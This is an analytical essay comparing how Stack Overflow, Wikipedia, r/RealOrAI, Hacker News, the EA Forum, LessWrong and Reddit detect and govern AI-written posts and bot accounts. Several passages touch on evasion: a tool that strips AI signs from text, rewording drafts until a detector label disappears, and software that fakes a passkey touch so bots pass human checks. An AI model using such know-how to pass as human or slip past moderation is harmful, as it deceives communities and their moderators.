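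The company also argued that there was little AI text left to remove. Philippe, a staff member, estimated in *GPT on the platform* that Stack Overflow was receiving 10 to 15 GPT answers on a typical day and that the rate had been falling for months. Philippe acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but thought it could not be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the estimate was right and moderators were removing far more than 15 answers a day as AI-generated, most of the removals were mistakes. But a successful ban would also reduce the number of AI answers, so a low estimate is not a reason to relax the ban.

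The moderators replied that they were not relying on detectors. user162327, a Stack Overflow moderator, said that no automated detector had been a primary factor in removals there, and that most or all moderators had not used them as a factor at all. It had been obvious since about the second week that detectors were unreliable. A commenter in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* described starting with a suspicious-looking post and then relying heavily on the user's history. Another believed that some people could identify unedited GPT output from the text alone at a very high rate, but agreed that more data improved the odds.

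A user's history is probably better evidence than a moderator's confidence in recognising AI text, because a sudden change in style, subject or pace gives the moderator something to go on besides the text of one answer. Inexperienced judges in blind tests were also confident, and they were often wrong. Moderators who had read many ChatGPT answers presumably did better, but nobody seems to have tested them.

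Even if the company was right that detectors are unreliable, that justified only telling moderators to stop using them, and its instruction went further. According to user162327, the private rules prevented moderators from removing AI text in all but the narrowest circumstances, however they had identified it. The strikers argued that incorrect answers and plagiarism would stay on the site as a result.

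### The settlement and the rule that followed

Representatives of the two sides reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. It barred staff from requiring moderators to act against ordinary users unless a public policy supported the action, and from imposing private restrictions like the one in May. The company also agreed to warn people who paste text into the answer box that the site prohibits AI-generated content.

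Stack Exchange then replaced the May instruction with an interim policy. Philippe, who had written the instruction, called it flawed and apologised to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. Under the interim policy, moderators can remove a post if they have one "strong" sign that AI wrote it or several "weak" ones. Some signs are ruled out altogether. Moderators need not submit evidence for each removal, but they must be able to provide it if staff ask.

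The lists of signs are not public. The company was willing to release them, but the moderators voted to keep them secret because people could use them to avoid detection. One supporter argued that only those who apply the signs and those who want to evade them need to know what they are. This overlooks users whom moderators wrongly suspend. These users can appeal, and staff can check the moderator's reasons, but it is hard for users to rebut evidence they cannot see.

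Several weak signs of AI writing are stronger evidence together if they are independent. Suppose that each of three signs appears in 60% of AI answers and 20% of human ones, and that 5% of answers are AI-generated. If the signs are independent, all three are 27 times as likely to appear in an AI answer as in a human one, and an answer with all three has a 59% probability of being AI-generated. But a careful human writer may produce formal vocabulary, tidy paragraphs and perfect grammar together. If the three signs always occur together, they count as one, and the probability is only 14%. The policy's protection for honest contributors therefore depends on a list of signs that outsiders cannot examine.

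One moderator said that the accepted signs were common sense and that, apart from the length of suspensions, moderation had more or less returned to what it was before. Another commenter objected that the company trusted moderators to handle spam and vote-rigging without such constraints, and had shown no compelling evidence that they made more mistakes with AI text.

The temporary ban became a standing rule. *UL help center article for our policy on AI generated content*, a proposal to copy Stack Overflow's help page to another site in the network, quotes the page's opening. Under the quoted policy, people may not use AI tools to generate answers, and every answer must be the user's original work or the properly cited work of others. If someone determines that AI wrote an answer, moderators will probably delete it, and the user will lose any reputation earned from it. The quoted passage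 does not mention answers that a person wrote and a model reworded.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the original ban, compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that people on Stack Overflow changed how they wrote answers after the ban. The comparison helps separate the ban's effect from that of ChatGPT's release, which came shortly before it. The result is not evidence that moderators removed the right answers.

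### Reasons for 11,882 tags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can tag a page with a banner warning that it may contain AI-generated text. They can also give a reason, which anyone can read. Because Stack Overflow keeps its signs of AI text secret, these public notes are a rare record of what people responsible for a site's content count as evidence. The notes mostly concern articles rather than discussion, although some editors cited an author's AI-generated comments elsewhere on the site as grounds for suspicion.

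Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected every such tag on the English Wikipedia from October 2024 to September 2026. They found 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages. Although 797 editors had placed tags, three of them placed about 70% of the total. Just over half of the tags (6,046) gave a reason. Only 52 of the 2,717 tags from before December 2025 gave one, compared with about 65% of later tags.

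The researchers labelled the evidence that each reason cited. A reason could have several labels, and these were among the most common:

| Evidence cited | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia's essay on signs of AI writing | 40.4% |
| The AI noticeboard | 29.8% |
| Vocabulary typical of language models | 24.3% |
| A pattern of AI use by the same user | 21.7% |
| Signs of a model from a particular year | 16.4% |
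| Superficial analysis | 16.0% |
| Promotional tone | 13.2% |

Like Stack Overflow's moderators, Wikipedia editors seldom relied on detectors. Judging from the figures, they cited one in fewer than 3% of their reasons. A third of the reasons included "etc", presumably to cover other signs the editor did not list.

An author's history is often better evidence of AI use than the style of a single text. An editor who has found invented references in five articles by the same person has good reason to check the sixth, even if its prose is unremarkable. Some editors also cited rapid edits or a marked change in a user's writing style. But a pattern is unreliable if the judgements behind it are, and an editor who misjudges a careful writer once will probably do so again.

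A few editors found traces such as unfilled placeholder text, a chatbot's remarks to its user, or links whose addresses showed that they came from a chatbot. Prose style cannot explain these traces, so they are strong evidence that someone pasted in a model's output, but none is among the 25 most common labels. The heavy use of a few other labels may partly reflect the habits of the three most active editors, since the percentages count tags and not independent decisions.

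The reasons became shorter during 2026. The share of tags with a reason of at least four words, not counting links, fell from 63–78% in January and February to 20–26% in August and September. The share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026. Editors increasingly gave only a link. Until April they mostly linked to the essay on signs of AI writing, but from July most links went to the AI noticeboard, where volunteers coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard by its main name, 1,475 contained nothing else.

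The three busiest editors were the first to give only a link as their reason for tagging, and others followed about two months later. Among the other editors, the share of reasons consisting only of a link rose to 47% by September. The number of editors placing tags also grew from 128 in June to 163 in September, while the most active editor's share of each month's tags fell from 53% to 25%.

A link to the noticeboard may reflect better evidence than a phrase such as "AI vocabulary", because several volunteers may have examined the author's work there and agreed on what happened. But a reader who sees only the link has to find the discussion to learn what the evidence was, and the article's author has no specific claim to answer. If editors conclude on the noticeboard that one account has pasted chatbot text into 200 articles and then tag all of them, the tags all depend on one judgement,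 and an error in it produces 200 false positives.

Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were right. Wikipedia's records would allow at least a partial test, because the site keeps every past version of each page. A tag on a passage that predates ChatGPT's release is almost certainly wrong. Researchers could also check how often other editors removed a tag after looking into it, although editors may remove a tag because someone has rewritten the text.

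### Opposite signs of AI

The researchers also asked high school students and undergraduates in Vermont how they recognised AI writing. They collected 74 surveys from at least 44 people, some of whom answered both before and after a workshop. The students most consistently cited neutrality, describing AI text as "super neutral" or unemotional, with no opinions. Wikipedia's editors instead cited a promotional or "too enthusiastic" tone and undue emphasis on a subject's importance.

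Both groups may be describing real habits of chatbots, which can hedge in a conversation about friendship and gush in an article about a small town. The researchers suggest that people notice when a text doesn't match what they expect in that setting. Friends expect each other to have feelings about a subject, while encyclopedia readers expect the writer to leave feelings out. A person can break either expectation without using AI. Someone new to Wikipedia may write an admiring article about a favourite singer, and someone who writes formally may sound cold in a chat.

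The survey used a small, non-random sample of students, so it cannot establish how common these beliefs are, but it does show that the signs people look for are contradictory. Over 90% of respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, yet some named grammatical errors as a sign and others named their absence. One person associated AI with both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors.

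A moderator who borrows signs from another community could therefore flag the wrong people. The Wikipedia essay warns that its signs are not definitive, but people already use them elsewhere. Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents, uses them as a list of patterns to remove from a text. Anyone hiding AI use can remove these patterns, but honest writers who happen to use them have no reason to.

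### When a group judges better than one person

Wikipedia's noticeboard and Stack Overflow's policy discussions both let people compare their suspicions. It is hard to test whether this makes their judgments more accurate when nobody knows who wrote the text. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where people judge whether images and videos are AI-generated, some posters know the answer. They label their post as a guessing challenge and privately send the answer to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a score summarising what commenters thought.

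In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the scores with the answers for 285 posts. The community was right about 72% of them, whereas calling every post real would have been right 58% of the time. It recognised 80% of the AI media but mistook 33% of the real media for AI.

Individual members did somewhat worse than the community as a whole. Elmas searched for comments in which a word such as "because" or "since" linked a verdict to a reason, and used language models to classify the verdicts. Of the comments with a clear verdict, 66% were right. The published figures imply that these commenters recognised AI media about as often as the community did, but called real media AI roughly 45% of the time. Pooling judgments therefore seems mainly to have reduced false positives. The individual and community figures are not strictly comparable,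 because posts with many comments count more heavily in the individual one.

Pooling helps under conditions that a simple formula makes clear. If three people judge independently, and each is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

3q² − 2q³

The majority is right if all three are, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). For q = 66% the result is 73%, and adding more people raises it. For q = 45% it is 43%, and adding more people lowers it. A vote therefore makes a group more reliable on questions that most members get right, and less reliable on those that most get wrong. The formula holds only if people make different mistakes. If all three distrust the same kind of photograph, their agreement adds no information.

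Elmas's results for posts with different numbers of reasoned comments are consistent with this, but the samples are small:

| Comments with a verdict and a reason | Posts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92 | 65% |
| Two, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| Three | 20 | 45% |
| Four or more | 27 | 85% |

The majority of three independent commenters, each 66% accurate, should have been right about 73% of the time, not 45%. In nine of the 11 errors, the majority called a real image or video AI, so a shared suspicion of real media probably explains much of the result. The mix of posts also matters, since the published rates imply that 14 of those 20 posts were real, compared with about half of the 27 with four or more comments. The 85% is uncertain, because 23 correct answers out of 27 are compatible with a true rate between about 67% and 94%. The table therefore does not establish that a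 group becomes trustworthy at four commenters.

Elmas attributes the community's advantage partly to members who find where an image came from, for example with a reverse image search. One person finding such evidence can settle the matter. A source was mentioned in 3.9% of individual reasoned comments, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. But 774 of the 821 summaries came from posts by people who did not know the answer and wanted help. The rules of the guessing challenges forbid people to reveal the answer in the comments, which probably discourages them from posting a source. The summaries therefore cannot explain the 72%.

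Commenters could also read one another's opinions before giving their own, so an early mistake may have influenced later votes. But discussion lets a member with good evidence change everyone else's mind, which a secret vote would not allow. A forum could get both benefits by collecting first impressions privately and then opening the discussion.

A new comment usually has no earlier copy, so moderators have fewer sources to look for. The closest evidence is the account's history, a chatbot's remarks left in the text, or a reference that does not exist. One person can find such evidence and others can check it, so discussing it can correct mistakes that a vote on style would repeat. A vote on style can still work if the voters are good judges, like the five experienced readers whom Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested.

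Over the year, the odds that the r/RealOrAI community would label a real image or video as AI rose by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to get better at recognising AI media, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. This pattern would appear if members had become readier to say "AI", though better image generators or a different mix of posts might explain part of the trend.

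## Two forum rules: the Hacker News ban and the EA Forum's automatic labels

Stack Overflow and Wikipedia exist to collect reliable answers and articles, so their moderators mainly decide whether a text should stay. People go to a discussion forum partly to hear from one another, and in 2026 two forums adopted opposite rules to protect that exchange. Hacker News banned AI-written comments and relies on readers and moderators to enforce the ban. The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, allows AI-written posts and uses a detector to label them.

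### From an unwritten norm to a guideline

Hacker News has never allowed generated comments, according to dang, a moderator who often explains the site's rules to users. In a 2025 comment, dang pointed to earlier statements of the norm from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and December 2022. The norm was not in the site's written guidelines, and dang was reluctant to add it because it arguably followed from the existing guidelines, the subject was fuzzy and changing quickly, and the community was handling the problem well. dang added that this might change.

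Leaving the norm unwritten mostly affected people who would have followed it. A newcomer who read the guidelines in 2025 would not have found it, and dang acknowledged that the guidelines do not list everything the site forbids.

In December 2025 a Hacker News user asked, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden in HN guidelines?*, whether to ban comments that openly paste in a chatbot's answer. These comments don't deceive anyone, but the user complained that long generated texts get in the way of reading what people have written. The count that found em dashes and similar symbols far more often in new accounts' comments than across the site came two months later.

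The Hacker News guideline, which appeared in March 2026, bars generated and AI-edited comments because "HN is for conversation between humans". *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, a discussion started by usefulposter, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments after a day. The rule was clearly popular, but stories on Hacker News have no downvote button, so the points don't measure how many readers disliked it.

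The guideline doesn't specify a detector or a list of signs. According to the Hacker News FAQ, a comment's rank depends mainly on its votes and age, but user flags, anti-abuse software and moderators can also change it. Readers who suspect a comment are supposed to flag it without replying or announcing the flag. Moderators use their judgement. dang calls Hacker News a "spirit-of-the-law place" where moderators deliberately keep the rules imprecise, and says that written rules mostly serve as a basis for explaining what the site is for. So unlike Stack Overflow's moderators, they have not committed to a minimum standard of evidence.

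### Why the ban covers editing

Many of the objections concerned the words "AI-edited". One user, edanm, said the line was very hard to draw, since a person might only ask a model for synonyms of a word. edanm added that AI editing is especially valuable to non-native English speakers.

dang had already explained in the same discussion that the moderators included editing to protect exactly those people. Someone worried about their English runs a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar, does not realise how badly readers will receive the result, and gets flamed for it. dang had seen many such cases and did not want vulnerable users, including disabled ones, to suffer for trying to improve their comments. edanm said that this explanation made the rule more acceptable.

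Whether the ban protects them depends on how readers treat polished comments compared with clumsy ones. dang's evidence is a collection of past quarrels, so it leaves out polished comments that nobody complained about. Another user, Teever, joked about a service that would rewrite any comment in dang's style, and bet that its customers' comments would be better received than ones they wrote themselves. dang hoped that this was wrong and that readers would learn to recognise the style. On Reddit between 2022 and 2024, comments that a detector flagged as AI generally scored as well as others or better, but voters may not have suspected that AI wrote them.

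A user called BeetleB made the strongest version of the argument about missing cases. BeetleB uses a model to catch slips, types the corrections by hand, and argues that nobody notices uses like this because they leave no visible trace. Suppose 100 people have a model correct a comment, and it fixes a few typos for 90 of them but rewrites everything for the other 10. Any complaint to a moderator will be about one of the 10, so the moderator may conclude that AI editing usually ruins a comment, although it did no harm in 90 of the 100 cases.

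The rule therefore mainly affects people whose edited comments sound like a chatbot's and people who obey it. Those who obey it lose a useful tool even for light corrections, which they could have made with little risk by ignoring the rule. dang's answer to such problems is that moderators must apply the rule cautiously, which helps the people they deal with but not those who read the guideline and decide not to comment.

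Other communities have been less careful about whom their rules exclude. In *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, Zorz (2026) reports that the moderators of a Reddit community for open-source software barred AI projects in October and added rules that shut out solo maintainers and non-English speakers.

### Complaints about "This is LLM" comments

If hostile replies to polished comments are the problem, a forum could also act against the replies. BeetleB wished Hacker News had a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop", because such accusations start pointless debates that distract more than the original comment did.

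In May 2026 shantnutiwari started a separate discussion of the same complaint, *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?*, claiming that every post reaching the top of the site drew at least a few such comments, and that they had come to mean that the reader disliked the article. shantnutiwari compared the accusers to astrologers, since anyone who accuses 100 posts will be right at least once and can boast about it. The arithmetic roughly supports this. If only 1% of posts are AI-generated, a person who accuses 100 at random has a 63% chance of at least one hit, and at 5% the chance is over 99%. Judging an accuser's skill therefore requires counting the wrong accusations as well as the right ones.

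The replies mostly suggested existing tools. One user said that generated comments and accusations both broke the guidelines and that readers should flag both. Others recommended downvoting, or ignoring the accusations. The guidelines already ask people to assume good faith and avoid shallow dismissals, which would cover most comments that just say "This is LLM". But readers can downvote only comments, not articles. Someone who objects to an AI-written article can flag it, which other people may never notice, or post a comment, which might win upvotes. The site's design may therefore encourage some of these accusations.

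In July 2026 a user proposed letting people flag articles as AI-generated, with the flag appearing only as an indicator. dang said this would amount to tagging, which Hacker News had always resisted, but did not rule it out. The moderators were more likely to ask people who flag a post to choose a reason, with AI generation listed among reasons such as spam and meanness.

The ban covers only comments, and Hacker News had no equivalent rule for linked articles, so another user asked whether being AI-generated would now be a reason to flag one. dang did not know, but conceded that it would follow from the plan. A menu of reasons for flagging would also let moderators count how often readers suspect AI, but not how often those readers are right.

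dang described the mood among readers as an "allergy". As soon as an article sounds like a language model, they put it in a low-status category. A user called grayclhn, who had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated documents at work, thought this understated the problem. When such a document contains a mistake, a reviewer cannot tell whether the author misunderstands the subject or merely failed to check what the model wrote. When it contains a surprising idea, the author may be unable to expand on it. A discussion site depends on being able to ask.

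In the same discussion, grayclhn wrote a friendly answer to a user called westurner, looked at westurner's other comments, and then said the answer had been wasted on text that was clearly written by AI. westurner denied it, and neither offered evidence that a third person could check.

### Disclosure on the EA Forum

In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (February 2026), Fairless urged the EA Forum to adopt strong norms for disclosing AI use. The forum's moderators published a policy on 7 May. Tremlett and Francis (2026) describe it in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* as a "liberal" option between a ban, which would exclude writers who find models helpful, and relying on votes alone, which would let weak posts waste readers' time. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

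Authors had to put a note at the top of a post if a model had written a substantial part of it. This included posts that a model had redrafted. They did not need a note if they used a model only for feedback, for finding statistics, or for pointing out grammatical errors that they then corrected.

Within four days, a user called Austin complained that the forum's default warning box was scaring people into disclosing every use of AI, even copy-editing. Fairless had opened the February post by disclosing a light copy-edit by Claude and Grammarly. Another user, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that a compulsory note in the first line implied something was wrong with the post, and that some people would write in a worse way to avoid it. Toby Tremlett confirmed that the rule was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less attractive.

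By July the moderators had concluded that disclosure was failing in two ways. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, were adding unnecessary disclosure notes. Others were posting low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

Both failures make a note less informative. Suppose that 10 of 100 posts are mostly AI-written, that six of their authors add a note, and that 20 of the other 90 authors add one out of caution. A reader who skips all 26 posts with notes will miss 20 that a person wrote and still read four that are mostly AI-written. Reading the notes carefully doesn't help much, because careless and careful authors can both claim to have edited thoroughly.

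The policy also penalised honesty. A careful author's post opened with a warning, which a careless author could soften with a flattering description of the work. Clearer instructions might have prevented the unnecessary notes, but they would not have stopped authors from misdescribing their work.

### Labels from a detector's score

Version 2 of the policy took effect on 3 July 2026, eight weeks after the first. Authors no longer have to disclose anything. Pangram, the commercial detector, scans every post, and the forum either leaves the post unlabelled or labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The forum does not label comments or "quick takes", its short informal posts, but asks people to say when they have used AI to write them. Posts from before 7 May are exempt.

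Moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a note, and found it "remarkably accurate". Tremlett and Francis do not report how many posts they checked or how they established who had written them. If moderators saw the score before they read the post, it could have influenced their opinion. An author whose AI use had gone undetected would also have had no reason to correct them.

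The moderators chose broad bands so that the labels would not depend on Pangram being completely accurate. Bands hide small differences, such as whether a score is 70 or 75, but they do not help an author whose human-written post gets a very high score by mistake. The placement of the lowest boundary protects authors better, because the moderators expect some posts with a little AI writing to fall below it and go unlabelled. They have not published the cut-off scores.

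Authors can check the label before anyone else sees it by saving a post as a draft and waiting a few seconds. This protects people whose own prose scores highly, although the obvious way to remove the label is to rewrite sentences that were fine, as Lizabeth did on Substack. Checking drafts also lets someone with a generated post reword it until the label disappears.

An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Tremlett and Francis do not say what evidence would overturn a label. How much this matters depends on who is wrongly labelled. Pangram rarely flags long human texts, and Requarth's *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* reports that it flagged none of 40 master's theses written by non-native English speakers before 2019. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 7%. Liam Dugan, who studies AI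 detection, told Requarth that false positives fall disproportionately on people who "happen to write like AI". Those people would have to dispute one post after another.

The label does not remove a post, but moderators separately move low-quality and off-topic writing off the front page, and they consider fully AI-written text overwhelmingly likely to belong off it too. They were also considering a setting that would let readers filter out AI-assisted posts, which would make a wrong label more harmful.

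Version 2 of the EA Forum (2026) policy was still in force in November. The moderators have not added figures for how many posts received labels, how many authors disputed them or how often the authors won, so it isn't yet clear whether labels work better than notes did.

### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, also began with a rule that depended on authors. Its 2025 policy allowed people to use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators can notice that style, but they can't observe how long an author spent.

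In practice, the rule about style became a ban. When LessWrong's moderators revised the policy in March 2026, they admitted that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The new policy defines "LLM output" to include text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person revised. The moderators define "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it". All LLM output must go in a visibly distinct block that names the model. Light editing by a model and research with its help do not count.

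They also extended automatic rejection to established users. The site rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold on its detector, and the moderators announced that they would lower that threshold. A mistaken rejection harms an author more than a mistaken label on the EA Forum, where the post still appears. A lower threshold is therefore harder to justify, although the moderators offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and exempt those whose authors stood behind every statement.

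Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, raised a difficult case for the definition. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. As written, the policy seemed to require an AI block around several of Nanda's most widely read posts. The moderators replied that the posts were fine. Transcription followed by light editing did not count, and all four posts Nanda linked scored 0.0 on the detector.

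In the exchange, one moderator clarified that a model may suggest changes to scattered sentences or move a section, but that rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy editing. The exchange also showed that moderators decide largely by the finished text. The policy defines AI text by how the author produced it, which nobody else can see, so a heavily assisted post will in practice count as human if neither the detector nor a moderator recognises it.

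### Whose words and whose ideas

LessWrong's moderators based the new policy on the argument that AI text is not testimony. Readers of a comment want to know what its author thinks, and they may ask why the author is so confident about a claim. If a model wrote the claim, the author may reread it and have to admit that they are not confident at all. The moderators consider AI editing risky for the same reason. A model can change the meaning by swapping a word or adding a qualifier, and its smooth style makes the change easy to miss.

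Brad West, an EA Forum user, objected to giving so much weight to who drafts the words. Someone can copy an AI's mistaken research into their own prose without disclosing anything, while another person can check every claim and work through many drafts with a model to express an idea well. Dawn Drescher compared the second case to senior researchers who talk through an idea and let a junior colleague write it up. Nick Laing replied that quality was only half of what mattered to him, and the other half was knowing that he was talking to a person. He thought ghostwriting was wrong too.

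In the comments on the EA Forum policy, one reader compared disclosure to the list of ingredients on food. Another replied that people need ingredient lists because they can't see what is in food, but they can judge writing by reading it. Reading is enough to judge an argument that states all its steps, but it is less reliable for reports of personal experience and for claims that readers accept because of who made them, and forum comments contain many of both.

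For people writing in a second language, the testimony argument can support or oppose using a model. A model may let them state a complicated opinion more accurately than they could alone. But those who need the most help with English are also the least able to notice when a model changes their meaning. The user David T said he would rather read a writer's own thoughts with a few grammatical errors than have them mixed with similar ideas that were not the writer's. Another user, titotal, recommended disclosure because readers who detect AI style without an explanation will assume the post is spam, which is unfair to someone who only used a model to translate.

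### One polished comment under each rule

Suppose a programmer in São Paulo writes an 80-word comment in English and asks a chatbot to polish it. The chatbot keeps every point but rewrites most of the sentences. The programmer later expands the comment into a 900-word post and asks the chatbot to polish that too.

| | What the rule requires | Who decides | If the programmer used no AI but seems to have done |
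|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, comment | Post the original draft instead | Readers who flag, then moderators | The comment may lose visibility or attract accusations |
| EA Forum, comment | Nothing, though moderators appreciate disclosure | The programmer | No label, but readers may still object |
| EA Forum, post | Nothing, because the forum adds any label | Pangram, then moderators if the programmer disputes it | The post carries a wrong label unless moderators remove it |
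| LessWrong, post | Put the rewritten text in a labelled block | The programmer, then a detector and moderators | The site may reject the post automatically |

On Hacker News, the programmer could ask the chatbot to list mistakes and then correct them by hand. dang's explanation suggests that the ban covers even fixing grammar with ChatGPT, but a reader probably wouldn't notice. On LessWrong, the same method would count as light editing. On the EA Forum, the first policy already allowed it without a note.

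The EA Forum's labels do not apply to the short comment. Tremlett and Francis give no reason for leaving comments out, but detectors do worst on short texts, so scanning them would probably produce more wrong labels. The longer post might well get a label, since Pangram often flags text that a model has only polished. A label such as "Mostly AI-written" would be accurate about the wording, but readers could take it to mean that the chatbot supplied the ideas too. The programmer can prevent this by explaining in the post what the chatbot did, which version 2 allows but does not require.

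If the programmer had written everything alone, they would struggle to prove it on either forum. Hacker News has no score to challenge, so the programmer could only point to earlier comments and hope a moderator read them. On the EA Forum, the draft check would reveal the problem before publication, but the moderators reviewing a dispute already trust the detector. An earlier draft with its mistakes intact would be useful evidence on either forum, but people who write directly into a comment box seldom keep one.

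## Reddit's bot labels and human checks

Reddit's policy of 25 March 2026 is mostly about who or what runs an account, whereas the moderators of Hacker News, the EA Forum and LessWrong try to work out how someone produced a text. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced the policy in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Permitted automated accounts would carry an [App] label, and an account that behaved like a bot might have to prove that a person was behind it or face restrictions. Reddit would also keep removing spam accounts and make it easier to report suspected bots.

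Reddit had been planning human checks since 2025, when the Zurich experiment became public. Social Media Today quoted Huffman's promise to find out whether users were human, and in some places whether they were adults, without learning their names. The problem looked more urgent by March 2026, because Digg, a recently relaunched competitor, had closed about two weeks before the announcement. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* attributes the closure to bots that Digg failed to contain.

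Digg's failure is limited evidence about the danger to Reddit, because the same number of bots does more damage to a small site. If operators create 10,000 bot accounts on a site with 50,000 human users, one account in six is a bot. On a site with 50 million human users, about one account in 5,000 would be a bot.

### Labels for permitted bots

According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit labels programs built with its own developer tools "Developer Platform App" and other permitted automated accounts "App". Reddit asked developers to register their bots and notified accounts it had already identified as automated.

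TechSpot compares the label with the "good bot" tags on X. X's label, available since 2022, shows the account of the person who manages the bot. Reddit's label shows that software runs the account, but not necessarily whose software it is. Neither company can rely on registration to find covert bots, since an operator who wants a bot to pass as a person will not register it.

An unlabelled account could therefore be a person or an undeclared bot. Yet Reddit wants users to assume they are talking to a person unless the account has a bot label. As more honest operators adopt the label, that assumption becomes more natural, and a covert bot gains more from not having one.

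The label can also end up on a person's account. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who uses a script for repetitive tasks but types every comment in an ordinary browser. If the script makes the account look automated, Reddit may label it as an app, and readers could then think a program wrote the moderator's comments. Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use, which would prevent this mistake.

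### What a passkey can and cannot prove

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks would use passkeys and Face ID, and that Reddit was considering other methods such as World ID, an identity system that scans people's eyes or faces.

When a user creates a passkey, their phone, computer or password manager generates two linked keys, which are long numbers, then keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site. To run a check, the site sends a random number. The device asks the user to touch a sensor, look at the camera or enter a PIN, then uses the private key to sign the number. The site can use the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, but it cannot work out the private key. Because the number is different every time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

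The user's face or fingerprint stays on the device, and the site receives only a message that the user unlocked the key. According to 9to5Mac, Huffman likes this method because "a human has to touch, or do or look at something". Reddit can learn that someone is probably present without learning who they are.

A passkey can show only that a human is probably present, because passkeys were first a replacement for passwords and were later proposed as a test for humans. A reader commenting under Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) pointed out that a passkey is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which a bot can also hold. An operator could write software that signs the number the site sends and falsely reports a touch. A site can defend itself by accepting only devices certified by their manufacturers, but many passkeys lack such a certificate,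 and requiring one would exclude some honest users.

A passkey also cannot show that each account has a different person behind it. The device creates a new pair of keys for each account, and nothing in the keys reveals that they came from the same device. If one check takes ten seconds, a person could complete it for 500 accounts in less than an hour and a half, and the software running those accounts could then go back to posting.

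World ID is meant to address this weakness. Someone who has enrolled can prove this to a site without revealing their name. The proof includes a code that is always the same for that person on that site, so the site can tell if they come back with a second account. Many people on Reddit keep a separate account for subjects such as their health or their marriage, and the code would link those accounts unless Reddit designed the check to avoid it. World ID also would not stop people from lending or selling their proofs to a bot operator.

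### AI writing is left to the communities

None of these methods provides evidence about who wrote a comment, and Reddit does not intend them to. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman says he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling you're using". He finds AI writing annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate. Help Net Security reports that Reddit plans to monitor AI-generated content across the site, but each community decides whether to allow it.

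The policy therefore treats an account's operator and its words very differently:

| Who runs the account and who writes | What Reddit may do | Undisclosed AI participant? |
|---|---|---|
| A registered program posts a language model's replies | Add an [App] label | No |
| An unregistered program posts a model's replies, and its operator is on hand | Demand a check, which the operator can pass | Yes |
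| A person pastes in a chatbot's replies | Nothing, unless the community bans AI text | Yes |
| A person writes every comment but runs a script for chores | Add an [App] label | No |
| A person writes every comment, unusually fast | Demand a check | No |

Leaving AI text alone has some advantages. Detectors are least accurate on short comments, so a sitewide ban would cause many wrongful removals. Communities also want different things, and a writing group may reject text that a support group for people learning English would welcome. Huffman also argues that votes and moderators already protect Reddit from bad writing, since "before there was AI slop, there was slop". His argument applies to text that readers dislike, but not to a persuasive comment with an invented biography, which readers may upvote because they believe it.

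Knowing who is behind an account does little to prevent AI-written posts, as LinkedIn shows. People there post under their real names, and LinkedIn already uses the company Persona to verify identity documents, according to Social Media Today. Yet AI text is far more common there than on Reddit. LinkedIn also cracked down on AI posts themselves in 2026, but Bloomberg reported that AI was still writing almost half of the posts.

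### What moderators say about enforcing their rules

Reddit leaves part of the problem to volunteer moderators. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen of them about AI-generated content. Some communities had restricted it on principle and others for practical reasons. Moderators found the restrictions hard to enforce because they had no dependable detector and their own ways of recognising AI text were slow and often wrong. They had some success limiting disruption by agreeing with members on what was acceptable.

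The interviews date from ChatGPT's first year, and a sample of fifteen people is too small to show how common any experience was. Commercial detectors have since made long posts easier for moderators to check, but short comments are still difficult.

Reddit now lets users hide their past posts, which leaves moderators with less to look at when they check an account's history. PPC Land reports that moderators complained in January 2025 about bot farms using this option. Reddit's automatic systems can still examine a hidden history, but other users cannot compare a suspicious comment with the account's earlier posts. The option also protects people from harassers who search through their old comments, so removing it would do harm.

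One moderator suggested that accounts should be at least a year old before they can hide their profiles, to raise the cost of running a bot farm. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists one seller's prices as 9.3 cents for a new Reddit account and 55.5 cents for one registered in 2022. At those prices, an age limit would add about 46 cents per account, which might deter someone who needs thousands of accounts for cheap spam but not a company that uses five to promote a product.

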